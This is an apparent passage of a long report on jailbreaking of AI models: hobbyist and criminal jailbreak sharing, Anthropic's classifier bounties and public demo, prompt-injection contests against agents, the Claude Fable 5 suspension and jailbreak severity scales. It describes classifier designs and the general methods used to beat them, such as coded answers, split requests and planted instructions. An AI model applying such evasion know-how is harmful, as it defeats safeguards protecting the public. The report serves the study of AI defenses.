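| 78 prompts on the website JailbreakChat | Liu and colleagues sorted them into ten patterns and tested them on ChatGPT, as Inie and colleagues report | Became a research subject: documented |
| 1,405 jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023 | Shen and colleagues tested a sample on six models and shared the collection with other researchers | Became a research subject: documented |
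| The popular jailbreaks of 2023 | Most stopped working on OpenAI's November version | Led to a changed safeguard: probable |
| Lists of jailbreaks kept by a few prominent users | Developers used them as a resource, according to Inie and colleagues | Reached developers: reported, with no particular change named |

Hobbyists' prompts have also shaped automated attacks. Shen and colleagues note that programs that generate jailbreaks often start from prompts people shared online.

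The third case is only probable because OpenAI did not explain the change. Shen and colleagues had also told OpenAI about their findings, but the company had not acknowledged them when the paper was submitted. OpenAI may have acted on the public posts, the researchers' report or its own testing. Whether OpenAI had missed these jailbreaks is also unconfirmed. They had been public for months, so the company could easily have known about them by June and either chosen to fix them later or tried to fix them and failed.

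### What criminals have taken from shared jailbreaks

People who want harmful help can read open forums too. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* describes research by Open Measures, a company that tracks threats across online platforms. According to the research, people discover jailbreaks on the message board 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram, a messaging app. Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote the research, says people use X, formerly Twitter, to advertise this activity, though he calls that part a subjective reading. IT Brew adds that the line between criminal and merely unethical use is thin, because breaking a company's rules for its model can be legal.

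Some of the harm is already visible. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examines a 4chan thread devoted to making sexual images of people without their consent. Participants discuss both jailbroken general-purpose models and models that anyone can download and modify. The thread includes people who teach techniques as well as people who misuse them.

*How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026), from the security company Cato Networks, follows one seller more closely, a Russian-speaking forum user called Trim. On 31 March 2026 Trim posted a tutorial with six methods for getting past the safeguards on Claude Opus, and another user replied with technical details confirming that they worked. On 21 June he returned with a product for finding weaknesses in websites. It combined Claude Opus 4.8 and a Chinese model, GLM-5, with 14 conventional scanning tools, according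 to Infosecurity Magazine. Trim said he had built it using access to Claude bought from a reseller for $4.

The Trim case is weak evidence about hobbyists, although Cato treats him as an early example of a broader trend. The forum was criminal, and Trim may have worked out his methods himself. Much of the detail also comes from his advertising, including the claims that one method worked 90% of the time and that a scan took under ten minutes.

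The clearest possible link to the open community is a set of leaked instructions. Trim said he based part of the tool on the hidden standing instructions of Claude Fable 5. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026) reports that the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator published what he said were those instructions soon after the model's launch on 9 June. Trim's product appeared 12 days after the launch, so he could have used Pliny's copy, but neither account says that he did, and Anthropic has not confirmed that the copy was genuine.

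Other sellers offer access without revealing the technique. Todd, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, reports that the security firm ThreatDown found a subscription chatbot marketed to cybercriminals was reselling jailbroken access to Grok. Its customers need no skill at jailbreaking, so one working technique can serve many people who would never have found it. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, describes a September 2026 report by the security company Sophos on a rival product, an uncensored AI service able to write malware. The seller pitched it as a replacement for jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude.

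If criminals can buy or download a model with no safeguards, a shared jailbreak helps them only when the protected model is more capable than those alternatives. None of these accounts measures how much criminals gain from the open community. Shen and colleagues counted prompts and measured their success rates, and Cato followed one seller. Measuring the gain would require comparing what criminals achieve with publicly shared jailbreaks to what similar criminals achieve without them.

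## What do bug bounties and public contests find?

The organisers of bug bounties and public contests give everyone the same targets and record how many people tried, for how long and how often they succeeded. Hobbyists, by contrast, choose their own targets, and nobody counts their failed attempts. The best-documented example is the testing of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which outsiders attacked first in an invitation-only bounty, then in a public demo, and then in several more bounties as Anthropic redesigned them.

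### Training a classifier from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not help with. The paper's example for chemical weapons permits listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry, but forbids help with acquiring, purifying or mass-producing restricted chemicals.

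Anthropic uses a series of models to turn this list into training examples. A language model without refusal training writes questions covering every category, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes any refusals. Software then multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A further model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and uses them to write new ones. The researchers also add ordinary questions and answers from contractors, so that the classifiers learn to recognize harmless use. If a new danger appears, they can edit the list and generate a new set of examples. But the attacks in the training set mostly come from techniques the team already knows.

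The 2025 system had an input classifier and an output classifier. After each token (a word or part of a word) that the model wrote, the output classifier estimated the probability that the whole answer would turn out to be harmful. The system stopped the answer as soon as that estimate passed a threshold Anthropic had chosen. The user kept whatever had already appeared on screen, so the classifier had to recognise a harmful answer from its opening. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained it on every partial version of an answer as well as the finished text.

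### The bounty on the prototype

The first trial ran for two months through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, including professors, experienced testers and newcomers. It told them how the system was built and asked them to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak got the model to answer. For most of the programme, participants could try once more after learning which answers had passed.

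Sharma and colleagues counted 183 people as active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The commonly cited figure of "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of the estimated range for participants' time. The central estimate is 4,720 hours, but it relies partly on participants' own reports, which may be too high.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. Under a stricter standard that required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five. Many of the best reports succeeded more by exploiting the marking system than by getting past the classifiers. Some participants reworded questions until they sounded innocent, and others obtained very long answers that earned marks by mentioning many things. Sharma and colleagues think these answers would have helped an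 attacker much less than their scores suggest.

One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to a software error that let users see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and they did not count it because the classifier itself had worked. A real attacker would still have benefited from the error. The report probably exposed a flaw that Anthropic had missed, since the company is unlikely to have run the trial knowing about it.

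The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website. That is too much for a commercial product, so the prototype's success was little evidence that a usable safeguard would work. Sharma and colleagues then built a more lenient version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, no single technique got answers to all ten target questions, which they took as a sign that the new version also resisted universal jailbreaks.

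### The public demo

Anthropic invited anyone to attack a classifier-protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants had to pass eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), later updated with the results. An automatic grader immediately showed them whether an answer was detailed enough. After two days, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

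Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. The first was Valen Tagliabue, the psychology-trained jailbreaker who later worked with Anthropic. On 9 February The Decoder (2025) reported that Anthropic's Jan Leike had announced the breakthrough but said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, as a team, won the prize for finding one. Hunter Senft-Grupp's jailbreak was borderline universal because he had to supply parts of the last answer himself. Andres Aldana also passed every level. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, two of the four winners used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid $55,000 in all, including $25,000 that it had not promised.

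| | Bounty on the prototype | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, by invitation | 339, open to anyone |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours over two months | 3,700 hours over a week |
| Questions | 10, on four kinds of weapon | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Marks, then one retry | Immediate automatic marking |
| Passed every question | Nobody | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None, after excluding the software error | 1, plus 1 borderline |
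| Paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The figure of 339 may leave out people who never passed the first question, because Anthropic's chart shows the same number passing it. The grader also mistakenly refused to mark about 1% of submissions, though Anthropic found that re-marking would have changed the result for only 0.26% of all submissions.

The universal jailbreak meets the standard for a confirmed miss. Anthropic had tested its improved classifiers against universal jailbreaks, reported an encouraging result, and then acknowledged and paid for one that outsiders had found within a week. The most successful strategies used ciphers, role-play, coded wording and prompt injection, all of which researchers already knew about, but Anthropic's tests had missed a version of these that worked on every question.

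The reason attackers broke the demo but not the prototype is less clear. The demo's more lenient classifiers are an obvious explanation, but the demo was also easier to attack in other ways. Anthropic points out that a real attacker could check an answer only by trying to follow it, which is much slower than asking a grader. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses as they appeared. Later bounties help to separate these explanations.

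### What Anthropic changed, and how it tested the result

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a second test of the older two-classifier design, this time without the public demo's time limit. Participants sent 695,000 queries and found 13 "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Four of these attacks got answers to all eight, and their finders reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. So the demo's instant grader can't be the only reason the lenient design was broken.

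These tests revealed two broad weaknesses. Attackers could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces spread through a longer text, or have the model answer in a code that looked harmless to a classifier that saw only the answer. Some of the successful strategies in the public demo used the second method, so the demo probably influenced the redesign, although Cunningham and colleagues credit their additional testing and don't say which finding led to which change.

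Such disguises also make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could develop disguises that reduce the model's capability even less.

Anthropic's main change was to have one "exchange" classifier read the answer together with the question, so that it could understand answers written in a code that the question had set up. This used about 50% more computing power than the old pair. To reduce the computation, Anthropic then put a smaller classifier in front to check everything and pass only suspicious exchanges to the larger one. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal signals as it writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of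 traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier.

Anthropic ran bounties on each design:

| Design | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Answered all eight questions | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 | 0.038% |
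| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious attack, which took 30 hours to find. That is encouraging, but one success is very little evidence. If the final system had been as weak as the two separate classifiers, the same number of queries would have produced 3.7 serious attacks on average, and testers would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The difference between the final system and the two-stage system could easily be due to chance.

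Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two designs. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with marking guides, and raised the top reward to $35,000. It also paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for jailbreaks that answered fewer questions. A participant with an attack that answered six questions therefore had less reason to submit it, which could have lowered the count of high-risk vulnerabilities even if the system were no stronger.

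The result for the two-stage system needs a bigger correction. No bounty participant answered all eight questions, despite more than half a million queries, but according to a footnote, a few experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues do not name these experts, but they thank the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and FAR.AI for testing various versions.

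Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests, from 0.38% with the 2025 classifiers to 0.05%. But in the newer paper, Anthropic's own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of ordinary traffic, and compared with that figure the drop is about a third. The reduction in computing power is much clearer, since the final system's classifiers use 3.5% as much as the old pair.

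### Contests that reward volume

Other contests have asked for many separate failures instead of one technique that works everywhere. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, more than 2,200 people tested eight language models in 50-minute sessions. Their challenges included getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or state something false. The event showed that people without specialist training could make leading models fail, but 50 minutes was too short for the sort of work that took Anthropic's participants 27 hours.

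HackAPrompt, which Sander Schulhoff helped to run in the same year, attracted about 2,800 people and more than 600,000 prompts. Participants tried to make a model ignore its standing instructions and print an exact phrase, so a computer could mark the results almost without error by comparing two pieces of text. However, success showed only that someone could take control of the model, not whether it would give dangerous help. Shorter prompts scored more points, which steered people towards compact attacks. Nobody beat the last of the ten levels.

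The Gray Swan contest of March and April 2025 was much larger. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers from Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, describes it. Almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents in 44 simulated settings, such as a shopping assistant or a system that handles medical records. The agents ran on 22 models, whose names the organisers hid. Participants had to make the agents break their written rules, for example by leaking private data or making a forbidden purchase. They could talk to an agent directly or plant instructions in material it would read.

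The organisers released new tasks each week and divided $171,800 in prizes according to the number of successes, speed and who broke each target first. An AI system judged submissions, and experts from the British and American government institutes decided appeals. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts. More than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded, which works out at less than $3 in prize money per success.

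Measured by session instead of by attempt, the violation rate was 12.7%. Attacks using planted instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, and attacks through direct conversation succeeded in 5.7%. Participants broke every model repeatedly on every type of task. Claude models resisted best. More capable models were not reliably more robust, and extra computing time for reasoning made no consistent difference.

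The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models. On most models, the attacks succeeded on nearly every task within 10 to 100 attempts. These models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest, so developers could use the collection to test models that the participants had never seen. Attacks that beat the most robust models were also the most likely to work on others.

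How much the contest reveals about in-house testing depends on whether the model had already been released. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped sponsor the contest, and for the several unreleased models it was part of the developer's own testing. In the released models, the failures remained after any earlier testing, but the paper does not report which weaknesses the developers already knew about. The headline count also mixes serious and minor failures and includes many variations on the same attack.

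### Should a bounty pay for partial jailbreaks?

Contests that pay for each success produce many narrow attacks. Anthropic's bounties, which reserve the most money for universal jailbreaks, produce very few jailbreaks, each of which takes a long time to find. The programmer Simon Willison objected to this focus on the day Anthropic announced the demo. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post that shares the paper's title, he wrote that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps.

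Anthropic justified the bounty in its announcement, *Expanding Our Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2024), by saying that universal jailbreaks are among the most significant weaknesses because they consistently bypass safeguards across many subjects. Sharma and colleagues develop the argument. They are mainly concerned about people without scientific training, who would need help with most of the steps in making a weapon and could not tell whether an answer was wrong.

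Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a ten-step process. The chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. A safeguard that fails on most single questions could therefore still stop almost everyone who needs all ten answers.

The weak point is the assumption that an attacker's chance of success at each step is independent of the others. An attacker can try a second jailbreak on the questions the first one failed on, or look up those steps elsewhere. Someone with scientific training may need help with only one or two steps, so a partial jailbreak could be enough. Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger for novices than for skilled attackers, for whom Willison's objection is strongest.

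Willison's criticism applies less to the original bounty than to what came later. That bounty paid for partial success, and Sharma and colleagues published how many questions each report had answered. They also showed that results depended on the questions chosen, since more than 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest. Anthropic later reduced the rewards for partial jailbreaks.

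OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer ten questions, and $10,000 for the first team to get all ten answered using several prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the questions to five, dropped the $10,000 prize and made partial awards discretionary. Both programmes put all findings under a non-disclosure agreement, so partial results may never become public.

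Free access to a model also attracts people with other aims. Some participants might have been using the programme for ordinary work, so Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from those whom the classifiers had refused more than 5% of the time. Anthropic also stopped giving participants general credits and instead gave them access to one model.

### Which bounties of 2026 pay for safeguard failures?

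There are two kinds of bug bounty. Security bounties pay for reports of software flaws, such as a way to take over someone else's account. Safety bounties pay for ways to get the AI to do something it shouldn't, and only some of them cover jailbreaks.

| Programme in 2026 | Pays for | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | New universal jailbreaks, up to $35,000 | Participants must apply |
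| OpenAI's bio bounty | Universal jailbreaks of its biology safeguards, up to $50,000 | Participants must apply; partial awards at OpenAI's discretion |
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of company information, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks out of scope |
| OpenAI's security bounty | Software flaws, up to $172,000 with bonuses | Safety problems that are not security flaws go elsewhere |

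OpenAI (2026) opened its safety bounty to the public in March. A researcher can earn money by showing that planted text takes over another person's AI agent at least half the time. OpenAI left jailbreaks to private campaigns on particular dangers. It may reward other findings case by case if they lead directly to harm and the company can fix them. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its biology campaign permanent and raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000 for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

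That month, Anthropic also invited security researchers to submit jailbreaks that get cyberattack help from Fable 5, for the company to review. Anthropic says it runs its older bounty to buy new attacks, to test whether its monitoring notices successful jailbreaks, and to give people one legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already public. A separate bounty covers the security of Anthropic's systems and its users' data.

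The largest reward increase of the year was for software flaws. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), the midpoints of OpenAI's reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average in November. A critical flaw in a main product such as ChatGPT now earns a base reward of up to $30,000, and exceptional ones up to $100,000 before bonuses. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* gives OpenAI's example of a flaw that lets someone take over a ChatGPT account with one click, for which the reward would rise from $6,500 to $51,577, including bonuses. The highest figure, $171,925, is also an example, not a payment OpenAI has made.

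An exceptional software flaw can earn more than three times as much as a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's biology safeguards, though the base reward for an ordinary critical flaw is lower than the $50,000 jailbreak prize. The terms of entry also differ. Only participants in the private programme can claim the $50,000, and the public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks.

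## What happened when an outside finding took Claude Fable 5 offline?

Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it ran a bounty of the kind described above. Participants spent more than 1,000 hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak, and outside red-teaming organisations then found none either, according to company remarks quoted by ITPro. In the month before the launch, Anthropic also moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. Three days after the launch, the model was offline for every customer. By then, outsiders had reported two separate findings that are easy to confuse.

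### Pliny the Liberator's claim

Soon after the launch, the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced on X that he had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, he said he had used several AI agents to prompt the model and obtained useful answers on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. He posted screenshots as evidence. He can't have spent more than three days on the public version.

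Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that Pliny had coaxed the model into answering after it had refused, which is possible with nearly every language model, but had not switched off the classifiers, which run separately. It also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information anyone could find. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had obtained truly dangerous content.

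Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a "jailbreak". Refusal training is a safeguard, so someone who talks the model out of a refusal has beaten one layer of protection. Anthropic reserves the word for an attack that gets past the core protections and gives real help with something like a biological weapon. The answers from another model may have an innocent explanation, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and a user might not notice the change. Anthropic did not say that this happened to Pliny.

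### The Amazon report and the export controls

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. It barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and left its other models running.

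According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security but gave no details, and officials had described their evidence only orally. Anthropic believed the officials were worried about a report they had received of a narrow jailbreak. It said the method amounted to a routine request to review code and fix its flaws. On 30 June Anthropic named the source as researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

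Amazon is an unusually well-connected outsider. It sells access to Claude through its cloud service and belongs to Project Glasswing, the group of trusted partners that get Mythos 5 from Anthropic for defensive security work. Anthropic's posts about the episode do not include what access the researchers had, how many hours they spent, what the work cost, or how their report reached the government.

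Some writers blame Pliny for the shutdown instead. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, written for the bug bounty company 0DIN, Hall (2026) calls Pliny's viral post the proximate cause. Hall wrote this four days after the order, before Anthropic had named Amazon. The method that Anthropic described on 12 June, a request to review code, also looks very different from Pliny's, so the Amazon report is the better-supported explanation.

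Anthropic complied with the order but publicly objected. It argued that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product that hundreds of millions of people use, and that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

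On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. In a letter to the company, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in their negotiations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's defence depends on the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. The margin makes jailbreaks less useful as well as catching more harmful requests. To see how, suppose that a classifier scores every request from 0 to 100 for apparent danger, and that only requests that deserve more than 70 could do real harm. (The numbers are invented.)

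If the developer blocks everything above 70, a disguise that lowers a request's score by 10 points will let through harmful requests that deserve a score of up to 80. If the developer blocks everything above 40, the same disguise lets through only requests that deserve between 40 and 50, which aren't dangerous. An attacker would then need a disguise worth more than 30 points to get anything harmful. The lower threshold also blocks honest requests that score between 40 and 70. And it protects only against disguises that lower scores by modest amounts. A trick that makes one kind of dangerous request look completely innocent would get through however wide the margin was.

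In July Anthropic published the categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to distinguish. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, authorised break-in tests, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can check who is asking |
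| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, fixing known flaws | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The margin covers much of the low-risk category and some of the benign one. Anthropic says the Amazon technique reached only this margin, as did every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June.

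### Could weaker models do the same?

To support that claim, Anthropic tried to reproduce the Amazon results on other models. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that all eight models it tested on the exploit could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. On 12 June, Anthropic had said that the vulnerabilities were minor and previously known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass.

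If these results are right, an attacker gained nothing from those answers. The results are weaker evidence about the technique itself, because Amazon's researchers used it on code that happened to contain flaws weaker models can find. Someone who used it on harder code might have got Fable 5 to find flaws that no other public model could, which is what Anthropic wants to prevent. Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of the capabilities unique to its strongest models, but its post does not report any test on harder code, how many attempts each model needed, or whether the testers told the models where to look.

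The exploit code is also hard to fit into the safety margin. Anthropic's July list classifies writing exploits as high-risk dual use, and the company says it blocks automatic exploit generation. It described the Amazon case as routine defensive work. That may be fair, since security staff often write a small demonstration to prove that a flaw is real. But then the margin's boundary depends on how simple the exploit is, a distinction missing from the list.

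This is consistent with the result of the pre-launch bounty, because participants had been looking for universal jailbreaks and the Amazon researchers had found a narrow one. On 12 June Anthropic said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that it planned to make universal ones very difficult to develop and to catch successful attacks through monitoring. Simon Willison's objection to bounties that focus on universal jailbreaks applies here, since more than 1,000 hours of searching for them gave little warning of the kind of jailbreak that took the model offline.

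### The new classifier and its cost

During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The company did not say how many attempts it tested or how far they varied from the original. The figure measures protection against one known technique, and the academic studies found that such results poorly predict how well a safeguard stops new attacks.

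The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but gave no figure, so nobody outside the company can work out how many harmless requests it blocks for each harmful one.

If Anthropic is right about the report, the new classifier may add little protection. The system sends requests that the classifier blocks to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. A user who repeats Amazon's request might therefore get much the same answer. The classifier adds real protection only if the technique could have drawn out capabilities that Opus 4.8 lacks, a possibility that Anthropic plays down.

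### Independent views of the safeguards

Most of what is public about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic. Anthropic says that the researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation who tested the old and new safeguards agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". Tom's Hardware reports that the centre reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted. Anthropic's summary comes from the company whose product was tested, but if it is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that had led the government to act. The two views are compatible, because a defence can stop nearly all attacks and still have a gap that worries officials.

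0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, provides a count independent of Anthropic and the government. It keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks and runs them against each new model on release. Hall reports that 130 of them still worked on Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8, but only 11 on Fable 5.

Hall credits Anthropic for the large drop from 91 to 11, but he treats 11 as a minimum because the suspension cut the testing short. The shortened run also makes comparisons with the earlier models unreliable, since some of the drop may come from jailbreaks that 0DIN had no time to try. Hall does not say how large the catalogue is or how much of it 0DIN tested.

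He also does not say what the eleven jailbreaks unlocked. They might have got past the classifiers for weapons and hacking, or only produced rude or misleading text that Fable 5's classifiers were never built to stop. 0DIN has a commercial interest in the finding, because the same post advertises its scanner, a product for testing AI systems against known attacks. Its count is useful evidence that old techniques work less often on newer Claude models, but weak evidence of danger.

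### Were these confirmed misses?

The table applies the three parts of a confirmed miss to each finding.

| Finding | Did a safeguard fail? | Had Anthropic tested for this harm? | Was the weakness new to Anthropic? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pliny's claim | Refusal training, apparently; Anthropic denies that the classifiers failed | Yes, for hacking, chemical and biological weapons | No, by Anthropic's account | Disputed |
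| Amazon report | Yes, though Anthropic calls the result minor | Yes | Probably, but unconfirmed | Disputed |
| 0DIN's eleven jailbreaks | Yes, by 0DIN's account | Unclear, because Hall does not name the subjects | Unclear | Disputed |

The Amazon report comes closest to a confirmed case of something Anthropic had missed. Anthropic called the reported technique a bypass and built a classifier to stop it. On 12 June the company was still working out what officials had seen, which suggests that the technique was new to it. But Anthropic has not said so, and its quick fix does not prove it.

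Anthropic predicted that people would find narrow jailbreaks, but that general forecast does not make the Amazon finding an accepted weakness. Pliny's method fits that description better, because Anthropic describes the weakness of refusals as longstanding and relies on separate classifiers for the worst dangers. The dispute is over whether he exploited anything else. The standing instructions he also posted, if genuine, are the only item that clearly counts as an accepted weakness, because Anthropic publishes such instructions itself.

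### Two scales for rating a jailbreak

In June the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to say how serious the Amazon finding was. In July Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks, on which it had worked with its Glasswing partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results:

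- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available. If the answer is nowhere, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

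The total sets the minimum level. Scorers may assign a higher one, for example when a developer has no quick way to fix the flaw or when the jailbreak works together with others.

The Frontier Model Forum's scale of November 2026 uses almost the same four axes, each scored from 0 to 3. Ferreira notes that it closely resembles Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, contributed to it. The Forum groups capability gain and scope under severity, and ease of deployment and discovery under likelihood, then combines them into a rating from low to critical. The capability gain score sets both an upper and a lower limit on the final rating. A jailbreak scores 3 on that axis if the model performs about as well as it would with no safeguards. The Forum was taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the scale before then.

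Both scales measure how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond the tools attackers already have, so its rating can fall as rival models improve, even if the developer never fixes it. This makes sense as a measure of harm. Anthropic illustrates the effect with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would get a serious rating, assuming no other tool could find it then. A jailbreak that did the same today would get CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

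0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores jailbreaks out of 10, with 25% of the weight on the share of companies whose models the technique works on, 15% on the share of models, 30% on the share of subjects it can be adapted to and 30% on the fidelity of the answers. A technique that works on models from three of five companies and on seven of ten models overall, adapts to two of three subjects and has an average fidelity of 80% would score 6.95. The formula doesn't measure whether the answers go beyond public information, so a jailbreak could score high with 0DIN and get a zero from Anthropic.

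### Scoring the Amazon finding

The table applies the Forum's scale to the Amazon report under two assumptions about the technique, to show how much depends on one judgement. The scores in the right-hand column are rough estimates from the public descriptions.

| Axis (0 to 3) | If it unlocks only what weaker models can do | If it also finds flaws that weaker models miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 2 |
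| Capability scope | Cannot raise the rating | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | Cannot raise the rating | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | Cannot raise the rating | 2 |
| Total | No gain | 7 out of 12 |

Scope gets a 1 because finding flaws and demonstrating one of them are closely related tasks, and a 3 requires at least two unrelated kinds of attack. Deployment gets a 2 because the request was simple but someone would still have to turn the result into an attack. Discovery gets a 2 because a routine request is easy to find by accident, but nobody had published this one.

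Anthropic's evidence supports the left-hand column, and the government acted as if the right-hand column might be true. A shared scale would have shown the two sides which experiment to run, but it would not have settled the matter. They would first have had to agree on capability gain, which requires testing the technique on harder code.

### What happens when secrecy lowers the score?

Anthropic's draft scale gives a technique the maximum discoverability score if it is already public and 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The same jailbreak would therefore be rated more severe if the researcher who found it posted it online.

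This is reasonable if the purpose is to decide what to fix first, because criminals can use a public technique at once. Anthropic presents the scale as a measure of real-world risk and proposes to base its response to a jailbreak on the jailbreak's level. It has not said that payments will depend on the score. But researchers also care how quickly a problem is fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that companies don't guarantee that they will act on a report, and under the draft a researcher who stays quiet may wait longer than one who publishes. Someone whose report has stalled could raise its severity rating by posting it.

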